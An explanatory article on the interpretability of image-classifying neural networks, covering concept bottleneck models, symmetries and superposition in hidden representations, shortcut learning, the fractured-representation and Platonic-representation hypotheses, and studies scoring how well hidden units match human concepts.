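# Interpretability of end-to-end image classifiers and the use of human-interpretable supervision

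## What is an end-to-end image classifier, and what would it mean to interpret one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as a species of bird or a grade of arthritis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers, called weights, in every step. End-to-end training fits all the weights at once, using pictures labeled with their correct categories, and sets no target for the intermediate steps. The resulting network can be very accurate without anyone knowing what it computed to reach its answer. This is a problem when the answer is used to diagnose a patient or brake a car. Researchers have responded partly by examining trained networks and partly by adding human knowledge to the training.

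### From pixels to probabilities

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network called Inception-v3 to tell 200 bird species apart. The network takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A photograph of a song sparrow, a small brown bird with a streaked breast, therefore enters the network as 268,203 numbers.

A layer turns one list of numbers into another. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines each new number as a weighted sum of the old ones, passed through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Most layers in image networks are convolutional,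 meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The outputs from one set of weights, over all positions, form a channel.

The layers between the picture and the output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they compute for a given picture are its hidden representation. One coordinate of that representation is a unit: a single neuron, or a channel in a convolutional layer. The last hidden layer of the usual Inception-v3 has 2,048 units, so by that point the sparrow has become a list of 2,048 numbers. From these the output layer computes 200 scores, one per species, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

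p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_k is the score of species k, and the sum runs over all 200 species. If "song sparrow" scores 6.68 and every other species scores 0, the song sparrow gets a probability of 0.8 and the other 199 species share the remaining 0.2.

Training needs a number for how bad an answer is. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which the tutorial *Linear Classifier* (2019) writes as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

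L = −log p_correct

A probability of 0.8 on the correct species gives a loss of 0.22. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and equal probabilities for all 200 species give a loss of 5.30.

That formula includes nothing from the hidden layers. Two networks could both give our sparrow 0.8 for different reasons. In the first, the 2,048 numbers respond strongly to the streaks on the breast. In the second, they mostly reflect weedy grass, because song sparrows in the training photographs happened to sit in it. Both networks have the same loss on this picture, 0.22.

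In both cases, the correction starts from the error at the output, which is the predicted probability minus the correct value (0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for the song sparrow). Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing weight changes, carries this error backwards through the layers by the chain rule of calculus. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. So a hidden unit changes because the change improves the output, whether or not the unit comes to match anything a birder would recognise. Practitioners often add a small penalty on large weights, which acts on the hidden layers directly but doesn't depend on any nameable property either.

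*Feedforward Neural Networks* includes an example network small enough to read in full. It has three yes-or-no inputs, x, y and z, and should output y if x is true and z otherwise. A person would build it from two hidden units, one active when x and y are both true and the other active when z is true and x is not. In the training run that the chapter reports, the network learned a different scheme, in which its default output is "yes". One hidden unit is active in every case except "x false, z true" and pushes the output towards "no". The other is strongly active only when x and y are both true, and pushes the output back towards "yes". The output is correct to within 1%, and a patient reader can work out why, though other runs can give quite different weights. The same chapter's classifier for handwritten digits, with a single hidden layer of 512 units, is tiny by the standards of image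 networks, but its 407,050 weights are already too many to interpret by reading them one at a time.

### What counts as an interpretation

Koh and colleagues picture a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a network. She might ask whether the network gave a high grade because the space in the joint was too narrow, or whether the grade would change if the X-ray showed a bone spur. Both questions use concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise in an image, such as the sparrow's striped breast. An end-to-end network offers no direct way to answer either question, because its hidden representation is a list of numbers without names, like the 2,048 numbers for the sparrow. Interpreting the classifier means connecting these numbers to concepts, so that a person can say which concepts the output depends on, and how.

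The simplest form the connection could take is a dedicated unit. Unit 12, for example, might have a high activation for streaked breasts and a low one for everything else. But the concept might instead lie along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of units. Perhaps unit 12 also responds to fences and unit 40 to tree bark, while 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 40 tracks the streaks on the bird quite closely. Anyone who inspected the units one at a time would then wrongly conclude that the network had no representation of streaked breasts.

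Researchers can also choose between explaining a finished network and building one that is interpretable by design. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished network without altering it. For the sparrow, it might be a heat map marking the regions said to have influenced the prediction. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, notes that such a map doesn't show whether the network has picked up "bird beak" or merely "bright area". A model that is interpretable by design includes a step that people can read. For instance, a concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts such as "striped breast" and then computes the species from those predictions alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, calls this "selective interpretability", because the part that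 turns pixels into concept predictions remains as complex as before.

An explanation of any form can be judged on its plausibility, which is agreement with what people consider the right reasons, and separately on its faithfulness, which is agreement with what the network actually uses. Nguyen and colleagues, who call faithfulness "fidelity", put it first among the field's unsolved problems because an explanation can be convincing but have little to do with the computation. For the network that recognises song sparrows by weedy grass, a heat map covering the bird's streaked breast would satisfy a birder but be unfaithful. The faithful heat map would cover the grass. Although it would look like a mistake, it would be much more useful because it exposes a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

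Comparing explanations with regions that experts have marked therefore measures only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the network, such as replacing the grass and measuring how the probability changes. The difference matters for training that uses human judgments as targets, because such training could change the basis for the network's decisions, or it could make the explanations look better without changing how the network decides.

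### Named properties before and after deep learning

Some image classifiers had human-readable intermediate steps before end-to-end networks became standard. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) described a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The system first computed hand-designed measurements, such as edge strengths and colour values, from regions like the eyes and mouth. Separate classifiers turned these into scores for 65 attributes, including "eyeglasses", "round jaw" and "gray hair", and a final classifier compared the two photographs' scores. On a standard collection of news photographs, the system cut the error rate by 23.92% relative to the previous best system, so a classifier with readable intermediate steps was also the most accurate on that benchmark at the time.

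Labelling was the bottleneck, because every attribute needed at least 1,000 labelled faces. Kumar and colleagues bought the labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept only those on which three workers agreed. They collected over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000. The labels were this cheap only because any adult can recognise attributes such as a moustache. Some attributes were also much harder to predict than others, with accuracy of 95.5% for "color photo" and 64.5% for "wavy hair".

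A more basic difficulty was that many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe concisely in words. To capture these cues, the same researchers trained a second set of classifiers on resemblance to 60 reference people (for example, a nose like a particular actor's), without using attribute labels. These classifiers cut the error by 26.34%, slightly more than the named attributes did, and the two sets together cut it by 31.68%. The vocabulary of 65 words had evidently left out useful information. Later attempts to make networks reason in human terms have the same problem, and a longer list of words might not fix it.

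*Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which there were no training pictures, which ordinary classifiers could not do. A system that has learned "striped" or "lives in water" from some animals can recognise a new one from a description alone. The dataset, which ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) documents, has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attribute values for each kind. The values came from an older psychological study of how strongly people associate properties with animals, so they describe zebras in general rather than the zebra in a particular photograph.

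End-to-end networks then overtook these systems in accuracy. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) tested hand-designed colour and texture features on photographs of 200 bird species. They classified 10.3% of the photographs correctly, or 17.3% when they supplied the true positions of the beak, wings and other parts. The end-to-end network of Koh and colleagues reached about 82.5% in 2020. That figure may be a little too high, because the network was first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and Caltech (2011) warns on the dataset's page that ImageNet may contain some of the bird test pictures. Such an overlap could hardly account for a gap of 65 points, though.

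According to Koh and colleagues, this history left the impression that one must choose between accuracy and reasoning in concepts. Attribute methods remained in use mainly in settings with few or no training examples. Around 2018, concept layers began to reappear inside deep networks built for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. The 2020 paper then gave a general method, which resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have as many units as there are concepts and adds a loss term that pulls each unit towards its concept label. A concept label is an annotation stating whether or how strongly the concept is present in a training image. Interest in such models grew slowly and then quickly, and the survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers on them from 2020, 11 from 2023 and 50 from 2025.

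### The bird photographs and the knee X-rays

Much of the evidence on concept-based training comes from two datasets, and the way people labelled them affects what the results can show.

The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Wah and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr and had Mechanical Turk workers annotate each one with 15 part locations and 312 yes-or-no attributes. The attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

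These attribute labels are noisy. Each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and where one worker saw a red belly, another saw a "rufous" one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote, and this has become the common setup. The training labels therefore depend on the species alone. A female has the same labels as a differently coloured male, and a bird with its belly behind a branch still has a labelled belly colour. The network can learn from these labels which attributes species share, but they contain no information about an individual photograph beyond the bird's species.

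The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity. Because the grades are ordered, the network here predicts a number and its loss is the squared error, which, like cross-entropy, depends only on the output.

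Radiologists graded each X-ray on ten clinical concepts. These are bone spurs and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) on both the thigh bone and the shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space, each graded separately for the inner and outer sides of the knee. Each image has its own labels, so two knees with the same overall grade can differ in their findings. Radiologists also use these findings to assign the overall grade, which makes the dataset an unusually favourable case for predicting through concepts.

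The study's data on these findings also have gaps. Except for joint space narrowing, the study recorded findings only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following an earlier analysis, entered zeros for everyone else. The findings then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they merged the two grades and worked with four levels instead of five. They also dropped eight findings, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training images, because keeping them had made the predicted grades worse. Two radiologists read the overall grade and the joint space on each X-ray, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but only one recorded the bone spurs and sclerosis.

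## Why do image labels leave the hidden representation undetermined?

A class label constrains only a network's output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Four arguments explain why this leaves the hidden layers so unconstrained, and some are better supported than others. The first two are that labels cannot fix the coordinates of a hidden layer or the rule for combining cues that always occur together, and both can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The third, that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, rests on theorems and on small artificial networks. The fourth, that ordinary training scatters a single concept over disconnected parts of a network, is still a conjecture, and its main evidence comes from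 networks that each draw one picture.

### The same outputs from different coordinates

Suppose that the last hidden layer has only two units and that a photograph of a song sparrow gives them the values h = (1, 0). The output layer has the weights w = (2, 1) for "song sparrow", so the score is

w·h = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2

Rotating both h and w by 45 degrees changes the hidden values to (0.71, 0.71) and the weights to (0.71, 2.12), but the score is still 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Rotation preserves the score for every image and every angle because a rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so (Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w·h. If the first unit tracked streaked breasts before the 45-degree rotation, no single unit does so afterwards, yet every probability and the loss are unchanged.

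Rotation is only one of the possible changes. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full range for two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. Q can stretch and skew the hidden representation as well as rotate it. To show how much freedom this gives, they picked a solution to a small learning task in which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form an elephant.

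A penalty on large weights removes much of this freedom, but it doesn't determine what single units represent. The solutions with the smallest total squared weights all share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. They can still differ by a rotation, since rotating the weights doesn't change their total size. Braun and colleagues proved that optimising for performance on new data, by minimising the error on a second dataset, still leaves the hidden representation almost arbitrary in these networks. Robustness to small random changes in the weights does constrain the representation, but also only up to a rotation.

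Real classifiers have nonlinear functions between their layers, which break the symmetry. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) acts on each unit separately, so the axes are no longer interchangeable with other directions. For example, the weights (2, 1) give two images with the hidden values (0, 1) and (1, 1) scores of 1 and 3. Rotating the values by 45 degrees before the ReLU gives (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), and the ReLU then changes the first pair to (0, 0.71). The second pair is now exactly twice the first, so any weighted sum gives it twice the score, and no choice of weights can recover the scores of 1 and 3.

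*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that with ReLU, a later layer can compensate for a change to the representation on every input only if the change reorders the units or multiplies each one by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives the same form of result for GELU, a smoother function that many newer networks use. Godfrey and colleagues also changed one layer of a five-layer convolutional network for small photographs, froze it and all earlier layers, and retrained the rest. Reordering and rescaling the channels reduced accuracy far less than a random rotation did. These results give some justification for inspecting individual units in ReLU layers, but much less for layers whose output passes through no such function.

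Training the same network design from different random starts can produce different hidden units. Godfrey and colleagues used a connecting layer to join the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another with the same design but a different random start. When the connecting layer could form any weighted combination of channels, the joined network nearly matched the originals' accuracy of about 91%. When it could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell clearly further, though by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. The two networks had evidently learned similar information but divided it differently among their units.

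ReLU networks can also differ far more and still give the same answers. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Correct labels alone do not rule out such a network, although ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce one, and they deliberately did not consider how a solution comes about.

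### More features than units

So far each feature could have had a unit to itself. A layer can also store more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Let these stand for a striped breast, a hooked bill and webbed feet. The hidden representation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature back, take the weighted sum of the hidden values with that feature's direction and apply a ReLU. A bird with only a striped breast gives h = (1, 0), and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is exact. With more than one feature present, they interfere:

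| Strengths of the three features | Readout | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two equally strong features occur together, each is recovered at half strength. A weak feature disappears when it occurs with a strong one, and all three features together cancel out. Both units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. For instance, the second unit's activation rises for a hooked bill and falls for webbed feet.

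Whether this helps depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely each one occurs. If each feature is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of images. A layer that used its two units for two of the features would lose the third whenever it occurred, in 1% of images. If each feature is present in half of all images, both schemes make errors on half of them, so there is no advantage.

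The ReLU is essential here. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. For larger layers whose features are either on or off, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) proves how many can be on at once before a ReLU readout misidentifies which ones are on. In a layer with d dimensions and suitably spread feature directions, the readout is correct for every combination of up to roughly √d features. If the features occur at random and a small chance of failure is acceptable, the limit rises to roughly d/log n, where n is the total number of features stored.

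These theorems show that superposition is possible. Evidence that training produces it comes mostly from toy models, beginning with work by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, in which small networks learned spread-out directions much like the three above. Those networks had to reproduce every feature they received, whereas a bird classifier needs only the features that separate its classes. Training on class labels doesn't penalise overlap as long as the scores are right, so superposition is a reasonable explanation for polysemantic units in image classifiers, though not the only one.

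Units can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them to give each feature its own. Two features along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each activate one unit. After a 45-degree rotation the features still don't interfere, but both units respond to both features. For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and not by what single units respond to. Lecomte and colleagues described another cause of polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), using small networks with more than enough units. Random starting weights sometimes favour the same unit for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. Making a layer wider therefore doesn't guarantee that each unit will have one meaning.

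### Different rules for the same labels

All rotated versions of a network agree on every possible image. Networks can also agree on the training images and then disagree on new ones. Consider a classifier with two input pixels, one showing the object and the other a marker, such as a token that one hospital places on its X-rays. Its score is

s = w_o x_o + w_m x_m

where x_o and x_m are the brightness of the object pixel and the marker pixel. If the two pixels always have the same value x in training, the score is (w_o + w_m)x, and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The following four rules all have the same training loss:

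| Weights (object, marker) | Score with both | Score with object only | Score with marker only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

A person would want the first rule, but the rule that training produces depends on the gradients and the starting weights. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to either weight is (∂L/∂s)x, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its starting value throughout training. Starting from (0, 0), training ends at equal weights, (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0.3, −0.1), it ends at (0.7, 0.3), so part of the final rule is left over from the random start.

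This result holds more generally for the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. Weights along any input direction absent from the training data don't affect the training loss, and the solution with the smallest overall input-to-output weights sets them to zero. In the two-pixel case, the absent direction is (1, −1), and setting the weight along it to zero again gives the two pixels equal weights. So even a preference for small weights wouldn't make the classifier ignore the marker.

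The classifier relies more on the marker when the marker is easier to detect. Suppose the marker pixel is always three times as bright as the object pixel. The gradient for its weight is then three times as large, so training from zero gives the marker three times the weight. That weight also multiplies a brightness three times as high, so the marker contributes nine times as much to the score as the object, or 90% of the total, even though both pixels predict the labels equally well.

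Deep networks have a related tendency, called simplicity bias, to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the class. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digits. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the vehicles still predicted the class. The experiment does not prove that all networks behave this way. "Simple" here means easy for the network to separate, which may have little to do with what a person finds simple or relevant.

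Better data can fix this problem in principle. The loss on a training image with the object but no marker depends only on w_o, so a single such image breaks the tie. But no number of labelled images can determine the coordinates, because labels can't distinguish between versions of a network that agree on all images.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

A network could follow a sensible rule in suitable coordinates and still be badly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training towards a fixed target usually produces this poor organisation. The paper calls a representation fractured when the network handles one concept through several disconnected, redundant pieces, and entangled when properties that should vary independently affect each other. In a fractured bird classifier, one mechanism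 might detect stripes on sparrows and an unrelated one stripes on woodpeckers, with no general representation of stripes.

Their main evidence comes from unusual networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and recording a hidden unit's value at each pixel produces a picture of that unit too, so a researcher can see everything the network computes.

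Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones to breed. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the chosen networks and sometimes added units. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an ordinary layered one that computes the same thing. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent to match the skull picture's colour at every pixel.

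The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and distinct units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork through all 12 hidden layers, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing single weights only distorts the picture. The researchers selected the examples they printed but released the full set. They found the same pattern for two other pictures and for networks that use only ReLU.

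Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they looked at the main directions of variation in each layer instead of at single units, and when they changed the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. These checks matter because the trained network might have tidy features along directions that don't line up with its units. The results suggest that it doesn't, though they don't exclude every possible way of reading the network.

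A bigger difficulty is that the evolved and trained networks differed in more than the algorithm that produced them. People had chosen the evolved network's ancestors by eye over many generations, and Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that this favoured networks whose mutations produced variations that people found interesting. The trained network had only the target colours to learn from. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment in which the same kind of evolution, aimed at a fixed picture and run without human choices, produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. The tidy representation may therefore owe more to the human choices, or to the absence of a fixed goal, than to evolution itself.

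Kumar and colleagues did not test image classifiers. Their network learns one symmetric picture from pixel coordinates, which is a very different task from recognising stripes in thousands of photographs. They accept that training on many examples might lead a network to represent a regularity as one thing, and that convolutional layers, which share weights, might behave differently. Their evidence on large models is indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed at the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 later got such sums right, which could mean that it had acquired one general procedure or only that its training covered more cases.

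Several follow-up studies have examined what causes the disorder and whether it matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that it partly depends on how the network is wired. When the researchers kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network but drew new values for its weights and retrained it, some of the hidden units became symmetric. Repeatedly removing near-duplicate units from an ordinary trained network had a similar effect, and reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Standard pruning methods did not produce this effect with the same number of weights, and the result also depended on choosing the right depth for each picture. All of these were again simple picture-drawing networks.

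Changing the loss also helps. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activations of the first, and penalised the first when its activations were hard to reconstruct. When the first network learned to draw a butterfly, the penalty made its units visibly more regular and left its output almost the same. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97. With the penalty, it typically needed 8,000 steps instead of 98,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen. Gradient descent can evidently find more regular representations if the loss includes a term for the hidden layers, though a regular unit isn't necessarily one that a person can name.

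Lehman and Stanley studied what happens when training continues, using the V-shaped function |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network that multiplies this whole sum by one weight can change the slope of both arms at once, while a network that builds the arms from unrelated pieces has to coordinate changes to many weights. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained both kinds of network on the right arm alone, towards a new slope and back again. The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better, unless the new slope was too far from the old one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues on purely theoretical grounds that fracture is a form of the same freedom as rotation, with later layers compensating for disorder in earlier ones, and that the difference appears when someone edits the network's internal values.

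These results make the hypothesis more plausible, but not all of them are independent of the people who proposed it. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote the original paper and also worked on the study by Sheppard and colleagues. That study does not establish how much fracture large models contain.

### Do representations converge as networks grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed almost the opposite view, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, images and texts are partial observations of one underlying reality, and as models become larger and more capable, they come to represent that reality in the same way. The evidence is that such models increasingly place the same items close together, even when their architectures and training differ. If the hypothesis is right, much of the freedom described above may matter less in practice,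 because few representations would let a network perform well on enough tasks.

Part of that evidence has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with the width or depth of the networks, whether or not their representations have become more alike. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after randomly re-pairing the items. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but the similarity in local neighbourhoods remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models increasingly match in which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

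Agreement between models also doesn't show that they have learned the right thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same content, and that what the hypothesis treats as genuine representation may be spurious correlation. For example, two bird classifiers that both rely on weedy grass could agree closely on which photographs are similar.

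Two networks can agree completely on which images are neighbours and still have quite different units, because rotating a hidden representation changes no distances. Comparing neighbours also doesn't measure fracture, which concerns how a network builds up its output and how it responds to changes in its weights. Large classifiers could therefore converge in the sense of Huh and colleagues and still be fractured. Only tests of their units and directions can show how many of those units and directions correspond to anything a person could name.

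## What do tests of hidden units and directions find?

Many units in trained image classifiers respond to something a person can name. But the match is usually loose, and people predict a unit's behaviour well only for images that activate it very strongly or very weakly. Simple classifiers can recover many concepts from combinations of units, but this doesn't show that the network uses those concepts.

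### Scoring units against labelled concepts

AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer. When the network is trained on photographs labelled only by type of scene, such as kitchen or coast, one of these units responds to lamps and another to heads. MIT CSAIL's *Network Dissection*, the web page of a project that set out to count such units, shows both examples.

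In the project's paper, also called *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined five datasets in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They then treated each unit as if its job were to outline one concept. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and compared the region above the threshold with the region that people had marked:

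IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

The sums run over the whole dataset, and a unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the marked lamps cover 1,500, and the two overlap on 100. The score is 100/2,400, or 0.042, so the unit passes as a lamp detector even though 90% of the area of its regions lies outside the lamps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

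Workers on Mechanical Turk also checked the labels. They looked at 15 highlighted images per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they confirmed an existing human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194 units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, workers confirmed descriptions for 57 of 96 units and accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the dataset has few words for simple visual patterns.

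One experiment tested whether individual units match concepts better than other directions do by randomly rotating AlexNet's 256 units, which loses no information. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If nameable concepts lay along most directions, the rotated units would have matched as many as the original ones. Training had evidently aligned some concepts with individual units, although the scene labels didn't require it.

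The number and type of detectors also depended on the training labels. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising the things in a kitchen helps a network recognise the kitchen. Networks trained without human labels, for example to colour photographs or solve jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Class labels therefore seem to encourage object detectors more than these alternatives do. Accuracy did not reliably indicate how many detectors a network had. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, to the scene-trained AlexNet barely changed its accuracy (from 50.0% to 50.5%) but clearly reduced the number of detectors.

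A unit's label also depends on the images used to choose the label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of one scene classifier twice, using two of the datasets that Bau and colleagues had combined. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with one dataset and a horse detector with the other.

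Keeping only a unit's best label can also hide that the unit is polysemantic. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) describe a unit that responds to circles, squares and the colour pink in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*. The unit is in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the study used 500 artificial pictures of coloured shapes, so the example is weak evidence of how common such units are in classifiers trained on labels.

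### Can people predict what activates a unit?

People might understand a unit that matches no word in a dataset. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with a two-choice task. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, and chose which of two new images activates it more. If the nine strongly activating images all contained stripes, a participant would presumably pick the striped image. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

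The examples were either photographs or synthetic images called feature visualisations. To make a feature visualisation, a program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, usually with constraints that keep the result from turning into noise.

The study covered 767 units in nine models. The smallest model was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014 with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

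With photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better with any of the newer models than with GoogLeNet, and somewhat worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Most differences between models were not statistically significant. Feature visualisations helped participants less than photographs did for all the models tested with them. The visualisations worked better for a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input than for its ordinary version, but photographs were still far more useful.

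The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested two models with less extreme images. Even at the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were feature visualisations. Units that were easy to understand in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one. The harder task was fair, because the less extreme images did not belong to a separate cluster of activations. The examples had taught people what activates a unit most, but much less about how it responds to ordinary images.

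Newer models did not score better, although there were good reasons to expect that they would. Larger networks have more units and might need less superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's. The most likely explanation is that nothing in these models' training rewarded units that people can understand, but the study doesn't prove this, because the models differed in several respects.

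*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found a flaw in the task. It repeated the task for two of the architectures but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should have had to guess, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out whichever image resembled the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original task, at 83% against the transformer's 80%, but the transformer's score was about 27 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50's was about 23 points above. The finding that people do better than chance still holds after this correction, but small differences between models in the original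 study mean little.

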